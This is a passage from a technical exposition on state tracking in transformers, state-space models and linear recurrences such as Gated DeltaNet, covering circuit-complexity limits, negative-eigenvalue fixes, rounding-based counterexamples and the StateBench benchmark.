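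The theorem implies that a dealer with five cups can compute the majority of n bits by following a program of polynomial length. This surprised specialists, some of whom had conjectured that a device with a constant number of states would need an extremely long program. The dealer has to read the same bits many times in a prescribed order, so the theorem does not imply that a small recurrent network could compute majority by reading the bits once.

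The construction needs five cups. When the order of updates doesn't matter, as with payments from a budget, every commutator cancels. With three cups, a commutator always rotates the row or leaves it unchanged. The order of rotations doesn't matter either, so the next commutator cancels and the dealer cannot nest a second AND gate. Four cups allow one more level of nesting, and five allow any number. Mathematicians call a group solvable if repeated commutators eventually all cancel. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of Barrington's theorem, which covers the word problem of every finite group that is not solvable.

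### Why a transformer stays in TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a constant-depth threshold circuit can reproduce everything a log-precision transformer computes in one forward pass. The proof replaces the transformer's operations with small circuits, one layer at a time.

The vector at each position takes up c · log₂ n bits for some constant c, so it has at most nᶜ possible values. That is few enough for a circuit to compute any function of the vector with a lookup table, using one AND gate for each possible value and one OR gate for each output bit. Including the NOT gates at the bottom, the table is three levels deep. An attention score depends on two vectors, so its table has up to n²ᶜ rows, which is still a fixed power of n. The circuit contains a copy of this table for every pair of positions, and all the copies work at the same time.

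The only operation that combines all n positions is the addition inside attention. Circuits with majority gates can add n such numbers, with suitable rounding, in a constant depth that we can call D. One transformer layer then becomes:

| Operation | Circuit depth |
|---|---|
| Score every pair of positions | 3 |
| Add up the scores | D |
| Multiply each value by its weight | 3 |
| Add up the weighted values | D |
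| Compute the rest of the layer | 3 |

Each transformer layer takes a total of 9 + 2D levels. Another three levels at the start encode the input, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L. This depth doesn't depend on the input length n, so a longer input makes the circuit larger but not deeper.

The proof doesn't depend on the details of softmax. A table can hold any scoring rule that works on so few bits, so switching to another such rule cannot escape the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the fact that transformers process all positions at once, which also makes them fast to train. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They note that their result does not apply to a model that reads its own earlier output.

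### The combined result

Together the two theorems give the following result:

*If TC0 and NC1 differ, then no single transformer with a fixed number of layers and log-precision arithmetic can give the correct final order of five cups for every sequence of swaps of every length, if it must answer in one forward pass without writing intermediate steps.*

This limit applies to a single forward pass, not to the loop that generates text or to the deployed system. Huang and colleagues prove that even a one-layer transformer can learn to solve such problems if it writes down intermediate states. The limit also concerns perfect accuracy, so a transformer counts as failing if it gets one sequence wrong at one enormous length. The theorem does not give that length or the error rate there.

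Extra width does not help much. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the limit that lets the width grow as any fixed power of the input length. With constant precision, the limit holds without the conjecture, because the cup problem includes parity, which these transformers provably cannot compute for all input lengths. If the dealer swaps the same two cups at every 1 and does nothing at every 0, the final positions depend on whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

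The same limit applies to following a chain of links. For each swap, we can link every place to the place where its cup stands afterwards, then find cup A by following the links from its starting place. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) uses a reduction of this kind for a task in which the input lists the links of two separate chains in any order and names a starting point, and the model must name the end of the chain that contains that point. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for every fixed depth there is a chain length at which no setting of the weights gives a perfect score in one step. Allowing a constant number of written steps doesn't change this.

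### Ten levels for 1,024 swaps

The theorem fixes the number of layers. If the number can grow even slightly with the input, the cup problem becomes possible. As in the NC1 circuits, we can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, because rearrangements are associative: it doesn't matter which neighbours we combine first, as long as we keep them in order. In the six-swap example, each pair of swaps has this effect on a fresh row A B C D E:

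| Swaps | Combined effect |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 4 | C B A E D |
| 5 and 6 | A E D C B |

We can work out each row of this table without the others, so three people could work on them at the same time. Applying the second effect to the first row gives A C B E D, and applying the third to that gives A D E B C, as before. Combining in pairs in the same way reduces 1,024 swaps to 512 rearrangements, then 256, and to a single one after ten rounds.

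In a transformer, each position can attend to the previous position in the first layer and combine the two updates. In later layers it attends two positions back, then four, then eight, so after ten layers each position holds the combined effect of the last 1,024 updates. The intermediate layers hold the rearrangement produced by each block of updates, rather than the order of the row at that point. This is true even if the question is only about cup A, because when the network processes a block in the middle of the sequence, it has not yet computed where A was at the start of that block.

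### Shortcuts and what they cost

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They consider only shortcuts of moderate width, since a wide enough network could memorise every sequence. They prove that combining updates in blocks gives a shortcut of logarithmic depth for every finite automaton. If the automaton's rearrangements contain no unsolvable group, it also has a shortcut of constant depth.

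For example, suppose the dealer has three cups and at each step either swaps the last two or rotates the row one place to the right. Swapping and then rotating right has the same effect as rotating left and then swapping. We can therefore move all the swaps to the end of the sequence if we reverse every rotation that came after an odd number of swaps. The final order then depends only on the net number of rotations (modulo 3) and whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A transformer can count the swaps before each rotation in one layer and add up the rotations, with the right signs, in a later one, so it needs the same number of layers for a sequence of any length.

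In 1965, Krohn and Rhodes published a theorem that every solvable automaton can be split into counters and simple memory units in a similar way. The general construction is impractical because its width grows exponentially with the number of states, but some tasks have much smaller shortcuts. Two layers are enough to track an agent that moves left or right along a corridor of any length with a wall at each end. This is a one-dimensional version of the maze task, with every attempted move visible.

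To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 updates. For every automaton, including S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. More complex automata needed more layers, and training was unstable, as accuracy sometimes rose and then fell.

The solutions were also brittle. On parity, accuracy fell when the share of 1s differed from that in the training data, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, the gated recurrent network from the maze experiment, stayed perfect in both tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformer counts the 1s and then relies on having learned which counts are odd. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a 100-bit sequence has 80 or more 1s about once in two billion tries, so a million random training sequences would almost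 certainly include no such count. The LSTM needs only the rule for flipping one bit, and every step of training involves that rule.

The LSTM also relied less on seeing intermediate states during training. When the researchers hid most of them in the S5 task, the transformers often failed to find a good solution, while the LSTM's accuracy barely changed.

### How many layers are enough

Liu and colleagues' logarithmic construction used different weights for each input length, unusual position codes, and no residual connections (the links that add each layer's input to its output). *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removed these restrictions. Its transformer passes the input through the same block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times (log₂ n rounded up), then through nine final layers, for a total of 89 layers for 1,024 updates. If each layer can have its own weights,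 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, or 45 for 1,024 updates. Combining one pair takes several layers because the network must also erase old intermediate results and work out which positions to combine.

The formula also shows that a model with 32 layers can handle 64 updates, and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) Suitable weights certainly exist for these lengths, and better constructions may handle longer sequences.

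To compare this with what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 updates. They used A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, which is also not solvable. For each model they recorded the longest length n at which accuracy was still at least 95%, and they kept the best of several runs. With between 6 and 24 layers, the results closely followed the line

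layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

So each doubling of the length required about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. The next table compares the two formulas. Its last two rows extrapolate the formula for trained models beyond the depths tested, and the last row also uses a length far beyond those used in training.

| Layers | Updates, by construction | Updates, by the trained line |
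|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 24 | 16 | 313 |
| 32 | 64 | about 1,000 |
| 80 | 262,144 | about 1,000,000 |

The trained models did better than the construction at the same depth, so the construction uses more layers than necessary. Adding width helped much less than adding depth. With six layers, doubling the width let the model track only about seven more updates. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors of about 2⁴⁹ numbers to match the 24-layer one.

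### What training puts inside the network

These experiments measure accuracy, but several different procedures could produce the same answers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside trained models to see which one they use. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, two families of openly available language models, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current state. Li and colleagues considered four possible procedures:

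- **Sequential:** apply one update per layer, from left to right.
- **Parallel:** find the answer in a constant number of layers, as is possible for three objects.
- **Associative:** combine neighbouring blocks, which double in length at each layer.
- **Parity-associative:** work out in the early layers whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, then find the rest of the answer by combining blocks.

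They used two tests to tell these apart. In the first, they tried to read the correct state from the vectors at each layer, using a simple classifier called a probe. If a model combines blocks, the number of positions at which the probe succeeds should roughly double with each layer.

The second test, activation patching, checks whether the model uses the information. Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence so that the correct final answer changed too. They ran the model on the altered sequence, but at one layer they replaced the vectors at the first t positions with those from the original run. They checked whether this brought back the original answer. In a model that combines blocks, information about the first rearrangement spreads to later positions at higher layers, so to restore the answer, they should have to replace at each layer about twice as many positions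 as at the layer below.

In both tests, some models appeared to use the associative procedure and others the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential procedure or the fully parallel one, even with three objects, where the parallel one would work at any length.

In the parity-associative models, some early attention heads attended mainly to rearrangements made up of an odd number of swaps. Whether the count of these is odd or even gives the parity of the whole sequence, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. As sequences grew longer than those in training, these models began to get the full order wrong before they got the parity wrong. The associative models generally handled longer sequences than the parity-associative models did, but the accuracy of both types fell steeply beyond about the training length.

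Chance had a large influence on which procedure a model learned. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could produce different ones. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two procedures, while Pythia models usually learned the associative procedure if they had already been trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Model size made little difference. The outcome could also be steered, for example by training a model on parity first, which led it to learn the parity-associative procedure.

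Li and colleagues caution that although each procedure would produce the patterns they found, the patterns do not prove that a model uses exactly that procedure. They also leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow situations described in ordinary text.

If they do, each position in a transformer rebuilds its state from blocks of updates, rather than updating a running record within the pass as a recurrent network does. The finished state at one position appears only in the higher layers. The next position could read it one layer up and apply one more swap, but the position after that would need another layer, and the layers would soon run out.

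### A deep model with a bounded context

The theorem does not limit any particular product at the input lengths that product accepts. If every token were one swap, an 80-layer transformer with suitable weights could track five cups through the 256,000-token context that Kolaitis and Sengupta use as their example, since the construction works for up to 262,144 updates. If a model of that depth loses track of the cups after 30 swaps, the theorem doesn't explain the failure. It is more likely that training did not produce the right weights, that the layers are also used for other computations, or that the model does not reliably identify the updates in ordinary prose.

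The theorem is a better guide to how the difficulty grows. According to the construction and the trained line, tracking a sequence ten times as long takes about 13 to 16 more layers. That is a small increase, but designers must choose the number of layers before training, and the model cannot add more when a task turns out to be long. LSTMs and some newer recurrent layers can handle longer sequences without extra layers once they have learned the correct update rule. For transformers, the experiments suggest that training is the tighter limit in practice. The models of Li and colleagues failed on sequences only a little longer than those they were trained on, although deeper networks can in principle handle much longer ones.

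The limit also applies only to some kinds of record. An agent's remaining budget is a sum, and a transformer can add up all the payments at once. An assistant that keeps swapping the names of three files faces the three-cup problem, which has a constant-depth shortcut. With five files, it faces the word problem for S5. Even then, the theorem applies only if the assistant must work out the current names from the full history in a single pass. It doesn't need to track the swaps if it can list the directory.

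## State-space models: recurrence that does not track state, and how it was repaired

With the right weights, an LSTM can track shuffled cups through any number of swaps, but it trains slowly. To compute its state after token 1,000 of a training text, it must first compute the 999 earlier states one after another, which leaves a graphics processor built for thousands of simultaneous calculations mostly idle. A transformer processes all 1,000 positions at once. State-space models, a family of networks that includes S4 and Mamba, were designed to pass a state from token to token and still train in parallel. They do train in parallel, but in 2024 theorists showed that their state cannot do some of what an LSTM's state can. A small change to the arithmetic has since fixed this in some related models.

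### Merging steps

A state-space layer is a linear recurrence, which means that its new state is a linear function of the old one:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The state hₜ is a list of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies the old state by the matrix Aₜ and adds the vector bₜ. Aₜ and bₜ can depend on the current token but not on the state.

Suppose the state is a single number, the first token turns h into ½h + 1, and the second turns h into ½h + 3. Together they turn h into ½(½h + 1) + 3, which is ¼h + 3½. The combined step is still one multiplication and one addition, so it takes no more room to write down than a single step. In general, (A₁, b₁) followed by (A₂, b₂) is the step (A₂A₁, A₂b₁ + b₂). Software can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, as with the rearrangements of cups, and process 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds. This method is called the parallel scan, and some extra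 merging also gives all the states in between.

A nonlinear recurrence has no such shortcut. Suppose each step turns h into tanh(wh + x), where tanh is a smooth function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Two steps give tanh(w · tanh(wh + x₁) + x₂), which does not simplify. After 1,000 steps the formula is nested 1,000 deep, and the obvious way to evaluate it is from the inside out.

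### The position in 2024

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba stay within TC0, like transformers. Their proof starts by writing out the recurrence in full. If the state starts at zero,

hₜ = bₜ + Aₜbₜ₋₁ + AₜAₜ₋₁bₜ₋₂ + …

The only hard part is multiplying the matrices. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so each product is a power of that matrix. Mamba's matrices change with the input, but they are diagonal, so their diagonal entries can be multiplied separately as ordinary numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute powers of a fixed-size matrix, multiply n numbers together and add up the results. They can therefore compute each layer, and any fixed number of layers. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such model can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass over the text without writing down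 intermediate steps.

This argument fails if the matrices change with the input and also mix the numbers in the state. We can write each swap of two cups as a 5 × 5 matrix of 0s and 1s, and multiplying a long sequence of these matrices is the cup problem.

The result holds for a fixed number of bits and for log-precision. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends it to precision that grows as a power of the input length. The step-by-step and written-out forms of the recurrence agree exactly only for real numbers. Merrill and colleagues assume that the difference is negligible on a computer, but a later result depends on it.

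Earlier work on state-space models had shown that linear layers can imitate any recurrent network, but Merrill and colleagues point out that this needed an unlimited number of layers. The limit on models with a fixed number of layers also applies to some familiar tasks, such as following a chess game. Five chess pieces can stand in for the cups, with a fixed series of moves for each rearrangement, so these models cannot always follow a game if the input gives only the starting and target square of each move. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

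The experiments used word problems over three groups, each with 60 elements, so that only a group's structure would make one problem harder than another. The first group was addition modulo 60, the second was a solvable group in which the order of multiplication matters, and the third was A5, the even rearrangements of five objects. A simple recurrent network learned A5 with one layer. S4, Mamba and transformers could not learn it with a fixed number of layers, and they also did worse than the recurrent network on easier state-tracking problems.

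Merrill and colleagues then let the matrix in a linear model depend on the token without making it diagonal. One layer of this model learned to track the objects and could still be trained in parallel. They left open whether such a model would be practical for language at large scale.

### Why a shrinking state cannot flip

Mamba also failed at parity, which is in TC0, so the TC0 bound can't be the whole explanation. In 2024, Yash Sarrof and others found that it failed at parity because it multiplies each number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1.

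Suppose the input is an unbroken run of 1s. Every step is then the same, for example h → ½h + 1. Starting from 0, the state moves through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 towards 2. It keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts until the change is too small for the number format to represent, and then it stops changing. But the correct answer keeps alternating between odd and even. With a factor of exactly 1 instead of ½, the state can count the 1s, but the count needs more and more bits, and a later layer has to learn which counts are odd. With a factor of −1, the state can simply change sign at every 1.

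*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended this finding to models with non-diagonal matrices. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies it. For a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the separate factors on the diagonal.

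### The Gated DeltaNet update

Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrence from December 2024, keeps a matrix S as its state. From each token the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, much as attention does, along with two numbers, α and β. It then updates the state:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and every key has length 1. The output is Sₜᵀqₜ.

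The state works like a lookup table in which the entry for key k is kᵀS. With α = 1, the update replaces this entry with (1 − β) times the old entry plus β times the new value. Entries for keys perpendicular to k stay the same. The update changes nothing if β = 0 and fully overwrites the old entry if β = 1. A gate α below 1 shrinks all the old entries at each update.

The eigenvalues of the matrix M = I − βkkᵀ follow in two lines:

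- For k itself, Mk = k − βk(kᵀk) = (1 − β)k, because kᵀk = 1. One eigenvalue is 1 − β.
- For any vector w perpendicular to k, kᵀw = 0, so Mw = w. All the other eigenvalues are 1.

The gate multiplies every eigenvalue by α. In the original design, β lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative. Grazzi and colleagues proposed doubling β in DeltaNet, the same model without the gate, so that 1 − β can range from −1 to 1. In Mamba, they replaced each factor s with 2s − 1. Neither change requires extra computation.

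### A sign flip and a cup swap

Setting β = 2 is enough to track the lamp. The state is a single number that a marker at the start of the text sets to 1. The key is also 1. When the input is 0, the layer sets β = 0 and the state doesn't change. When the input is 1, it sets β = 2 and v = 0, so the state becomes (1 − 2)S = −S. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the state takes the values −1, −1, 1, −1. A negative state means the number of 1s so far is odd.

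To represent a cup swap, take a state with two numbers, a and b, and the key k = (1/√2, −1/√2). Then 2kkᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and subtracting it from the identity gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This matrix turns (a, b) into (b, a), which is a reflection across the line a = b.

With five cups the state has five numbers, and the key has 1/√2 and −1/√2 in the two places to be swapped and 0 elsewhere. If we number the cups A to E from 1 to 5, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives

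(1, 2, 3, 4, 5) → (2, 1, 3, 4, 5) → (2, 3, 1, 4, 5)

which is B C A D E, as it should be. The network needs one layer and five numbers, however many swaps the dealer makes.

In the original range, the same key with β = 1 turns both a and b into their average, (a + b)/2. The layer can blend two cups but cannot swap them, and blending them this way erases the difference between them.

A trained layer can only approximate β = 2, because it computes β with a smooth function that approaches its limits without reaching them. If β is 1.99, each flip multiplies the state by −0.99, and after 1,000 flips only about 0.004% of its size is left. Low-precision number formats can help by rounding 1.99999 to 2.

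### What negative eigenvalues add

Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrence with a fixed number of bits and layers can compute parity at every length only if some matrix in some layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or not a real number. On a run of 1s, the model multiplies by the same matrix repeatedly. If all the matrix's eigenvalues are zero or positive, each entry of the product is eventually dominated by its fastest-growing term, so it converges or overflows. After rounding, the state eventually becomes constant, so the next layer receives a constant input and the same argument applies to it.

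Even with negative eigenvalues, a single layer whose eigenvalues are all real ends up alternating between at most two states on a run of 1s. It can therefore track whether the number of 1s is odd or even, but it cannot count in threes. Stacking such layers can produce cycles of four or eight states, but never three. Mamba's matrices are diagonal with real entries, so the same limit applies to Mamba even when its eigenvalues can be negative.

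DeltaNet can get past this limit by combining reflections. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, and doing this three times restores the original order. Each swap is a reflection, and two reflections together can make a rotation, which has eigenvalues that are not real. A two-layer DeltaNet can use such rotations to add modulo any number. The first layer can mark each step as odd or even, so that the second layer alternates between two reflections.

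If each step may apply several reflections, one layer can track any system whose updates are rearrangements. A rearrangement that moves m objects takes at most m − 1 swaps, so any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four. Products of such matrices can also run every other finite automaton, but in the worst case the construction of Grazzi and colleagues needs exponentially many layers in the number of states.

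The networks were trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. Each score in the table is the best of three runs, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. sLSTM is a recent nonlinear descendant of the LSTM.

| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| sLSTM | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| Mamba, original | 0.000 | 0.095 |
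| Mamba, with negative eigenvalues | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, original | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, with negative eigenvalues | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Parity went from guessing to perfect in both linear models, while modular arithmetic improved much more in DeltaNet, as the theory predicts. (The designers of sLSTM had reported a perfect score on modular arithmetic, which Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce.)

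The five-cup results follow the theory even more closely. When every update was a single swap or no change, a one-layer modified DeltaNet learned the task fully, while the original with five layers generalised only slightly beyond the training length. When the updates could be any of the 120 rearrangements, one reflection per step was not enough, and no model got a whole sequence right even at length 30. Grazzi and colleagues then spread each rearrangement over four tokens, so the network could use four reflections for it. With this change, the modified five-layer DeltaNet did very well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements.

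On ordinary text the gains were small. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Training was stable, and the modified models predicted code and mathematics better. But their overall prediction error on held-out text was slightly higher, and the larger model's average on standard benchmarks fell from 53.1 to 52.4. The same change made Mamba worse at predicting all four kinds of text tested. Mamba-2 and some other diagonal models also rely on multiplying long series of factors by adding their logarithms. The change rules this method out, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

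### More reflections, or a reflection and a gate

DeltaProduct, which Siems and others proposed in 2025, applies several reflections per token by multiplying several DeltaNet matrices together. With two, one layer can rotate and so count in threes, and with four it can carry out any rearrangement of five cups in one step. The computation needed for the recurrence grows in proportion to the number of reflections, so designers have to weigh how much tracking they want per token against the added computation.

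Reflections are a poor way to erase a state because they lose no information. A DeltaNet matrix with β = 1 removes only one direction, so clearing a state of n numbers takes n of them. A diagonal matrix of zeros clears it in one step. Grazzi and colleagues therefore see promise in models that combine both kinds of matrix, such as Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, the seventh version of a family of recurrent language models. Gated DeltaNet can clear its whole table by setting α to 0.

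In 2024 it was unclear how much several layers of DeltaNet could compute with only one reflection per token. William Merrill and others answered this in 2026, according to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). They proved that Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can run every finite automaton using a fixed number of bits, provided that a fixed piece of text comes before the input. This includes solving the S5 word problem at every length in a single pass over the text, and the proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture.

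### A counterexample made of rounding errors

The same 2026 paper also reports an exception to the theorem on parity. It gives a Gated DeltaNet layer with β = 1, and therefore eigenvalues 1 and 0, that recognises strings of even length.

The key is (−3/5, 4/5), and the state has two numbers, each stored as a whole number of twenty-fifths. In those units, one step turns (a, b) into

( 16a/25 + 12b/25, 12a/25 + 9b/25 )

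and the computer rounds each of the four products to the nearest whole number before adding. Starting from (9, 8), the first two products are 5.76 and 3.84, which round to 6 and 4 and add up to 10. The other two are 4.32 and 2.88, which round to 4 and 3 and add up to 7. A second step leads from (10, 7) back to (9, 8).

| Steps | Exact arithmetic | Each product rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 8 | 9, 8 |
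| 1 | 9.6, 7.2 | 10, 7 |
| 2 | 9.6, 7.2 | 9, 8 |
| 3 | 9.6, 7.2 | 10, 7 |

With exact arithmetic, the state stops changing after one step, as the theorem implies. With rounding, the state alternates forever, and a later layer can tell odd from even by checking whether the two numbers differ by more than 2. A second example in the paper uses ordinary rounding to two decimal places. The researchers worked out these numbers with the help of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

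The theorem still stands. To keep the proof manageable, Grazzi and colleagues assumed that the computer multiplies all the matrices with unlimited precision and rounds only afterwards. The new construction instead rounds after every multiplication, which is closer to what chips do.

But this construction only works if the computer goes through the steps in order. A parallel scan first merges the steps by multiplying the matrix by itself, which in this example gives the original matrix, even with the same rounding. The scan would therefore give (10, 7) after every step instead of alternating. A model that relied on this effect could behave differently in parallel training and in step-by-step use. The motivation for seeking such a construction was that trained models with nonnegative eigenvalues had passed tests that seemed to need negative ones, but the paper does not show that those models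 use rounding errors.

A model can also get around the restriction without rounding. Take two matrices, one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the other with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). All their eigenvalues are 1. Applying the first and then the second to the state (1, 0) gives (1, −1). Repeating the pair gives (0, −1), then (−1, 0), and the state returns to (1, 0) after six applications of the pair. A model that applies both matrices at each step can therefore compute parity with exact arithmetic. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the eigenvalues of the matrices' product are not real. But Gated DeltaNet cannot form either matrix, because both can lengthen a vector, which its own matrices never do.

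### Nonlinear recurrence returns

LSTMs never had these problems with parity, and other researchers have gone back to nonlinear recurrence. The usual objections are that it trains slowly and predicts language badly. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bad predictions come mainly from the state being too small. An LSTM's state is a vector, and the weight matrix that updates it grows with the square of the vector's length. A state of 4,096 numbers would need a matrix with nearly 17 million weights. Linear models such as Gated DeltaNet hold that many numbers in a 64 × 64 table, which they fill by multiplying keys with values. M²RNN uses the same kind of table but updates it with a nonlinear function.

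Mishra and colleagues report that M²RNN tracks three cups perfectly on sequences longer than those in training. This easier problem has a constant-depth shortcut. For harder problems, they argue from theory that M²RNN can compute anything an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network can. They also tested M²RNN layers in language models that include attention layers. At seven billion parameters, these models predicted text better than comparable models with Gated DeltaNet layers, with recurrent states only a third as large.

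M²RNN still has to compute its states one after another. Mishra and colleagues make each step efficient by turning it into a matrix multiplication of a shape that graphics processors handle well, and they suggest using few such layers. Replacing a single recurrent layer in an existing model with an M²RNN layer gave about the same accuracy as replacing them all, and slowed training very little.

Other groups have tried to remove the waiting altogether. Their methods, among them DEER, ELK and ParaRNN, treat the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and solve it with Newton's method:

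1. Guess the states at all positions.
2. Near each guess, replace the curved function f with a straight line that touches it there. This turns the nonlinear recurrence into a linear one.
3. Solve the linear recurrence with a parallel scan, and use the result as the next guess.
4. Repeat until the guesses stop changing.

The first state is correct after one round because the starting state is known, the second is correct after two rounds, and so on. In exact arithmetic, the method therefore always reaches the right answer, but in the worst case it takes as many rounds as there are tokens. It saves time only if it converges much sooner, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds a given network will need. Step 2 also needs a full matrix of slopes for every token, which takes a lot of memory. ParaRNN avoids this by letting each number in the state feed back only into itself. As Ring's result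 about units with such loops would suggest, this gives up much of the computational power that was the reason for using a nonlinear recurrence. According to Mishra and colleagues, who have a competing design, computing the states in order may turn out to be more efficient.

### Does state tracking rule out parallel training?

When Merrill and Sabharwal proved the limit on transformers, they speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. But Grazzi and colleagues present models that track state and train in parallel. Both can be right, because they mean different things by "parallel". The table shows how the depth of the computation grows with the number of tokens n, and whether weights exist that can track five cups at every length in one pass, with no written steps.

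| Model | Depth for n tokens | Five cups at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S4, Mamba | constant | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | log n | open |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | log n | yes |
| LSTM, M²RNN | n, if computed in order | yes |

Training can be fast without constant depth. A scan over a million tokens takes about 20 rounds of merging, and in practice software gets a similar benefit by splitting the text into chunks and processing each chunk with large matrix multiplications. For systems with a modest number of states, such as five cups, a model can track state fully and still train in parallel.

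Some papers miss this by treating all linear models alike. Mishra and colleagues list Gated DeltaNet among the models with diagonal or unchanging matrices, which the 2024 proof covers, but its matrix is neither diagonal nor unchanging. They grant that models with richer matrices can track more, but object that training them is stable only if the matrices never enlarge the state. DeltaNet's matrices meet this condition automatically, because a reflection does not change a vector's length.

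Speed and state tracking still conflict for systems with very many states, because a scan is fast only if a merged step has a short description. For five cups, the merged step is a 5 × 5 matrix. But for a program with 100 bits of memory, whose instructions can change those bits in any way, describing the effect of a long series of instructions may take a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows. A nonlinear network with a few hundred units can carry out many such instructions one at a time, so its advantage is that it can be small.

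Developers have begun to use the repaired recurrence in language models of practical size. Olmo Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2026, combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues.

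## StateBench: four grades of state tracking, tested on current models

Much of what an agent has to remember is easier to track than five shuffled cups. Once it has accepted a contract, that fact never changes. The folder it is working in changes often, but only the latest move matters. Its remaining budget is a running sum, and only a record like the five swapped file names is as hard as the cups. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Jackson Petty, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal divide state tracking into four grades of this kind. They work out which networks can handle each grade in theory, and they built a test, StateBench, to see what models do in practice. (Microsoft (2026) uses almost the same name, STATE-Bench, for an unrelated test of whether agents improve with experience.)

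### Four ways to change a variable

Suppose a program has three variables, x = 10, y = 20 and a scratch variable t = 5, and it swaps x and y by way of t. StateBench starts from sequences like this one and rewrites them into three easier versions:

| Grade | The three lines | Final x, y, t |
|---|---|---|
| Set-once | t = 5; x = 10; y = 20 | 10, 20, 5 |
| Overwrite | t = 10; x = 20; y = 10 | 20, 10, 10 |
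| Self-update | t = t + 5; x = x + 10; y = y + 90 | 20, 10, 10 |
| Swap | t = x; x = y; y = t | 20, 10, 10 |

Sums wrap around at 100, so 20 + 90 gives 10. The four versions have the same variables and change them at the same points, so a difference in scores must come from the kind of update.

In the set-once version, every line that sets x repeats its first value, so any of them gives the answer. With overwrites, the last line that sets x gives the answer. With self-updates, the answer may not appear in the text, and the reader has to add up all the changes to x since it was last set to a fixed value. With swaps, the reader also has to track the other variables, because any of their values may end up in x.

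StateBench uses 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables plus the scratch variable. Swapping two or four variables is like swapping two or four cups, which is a solvable problem, so only the swap items with 8 or 16 variables are as hard in theory as five cups.

### Flip-flops and counters

The grades come from the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, which shows that any finite automaton, solvable or not, can be split into a chain of simple parts. Each part receives the input and the states of the parts before it, and no part feeds back to an earlier one. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) compares such a chain to the stacked layers of a neural network.

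The theorem needs two kinds of parts, flip-flops and simple groups. A flip-flop holds one of two values, and an input can set it to either value or leave it alone. A simple group is a system of reversible moves that cannot be split further. The smallest simple groups are counters that wrap around at a prime number, such as the lamp, which counts modulo 2. The smallest simple group that is not a counter is A5, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects.

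Each grade corresponds to a set of permitted parts:

- **Set-once** (r-trivial, in the mathematical literature) needs only latches, which can switch once and never switch back.
- **Overwrite** (aperiodic) needs flip-flops.
- **Self-update** (solvable) needs flip-flops and counters.
- **Swap** (general) may need any simple group, including A5.

The three-cup problem therefore belongs to the self-update grade, since it splits into two counters.

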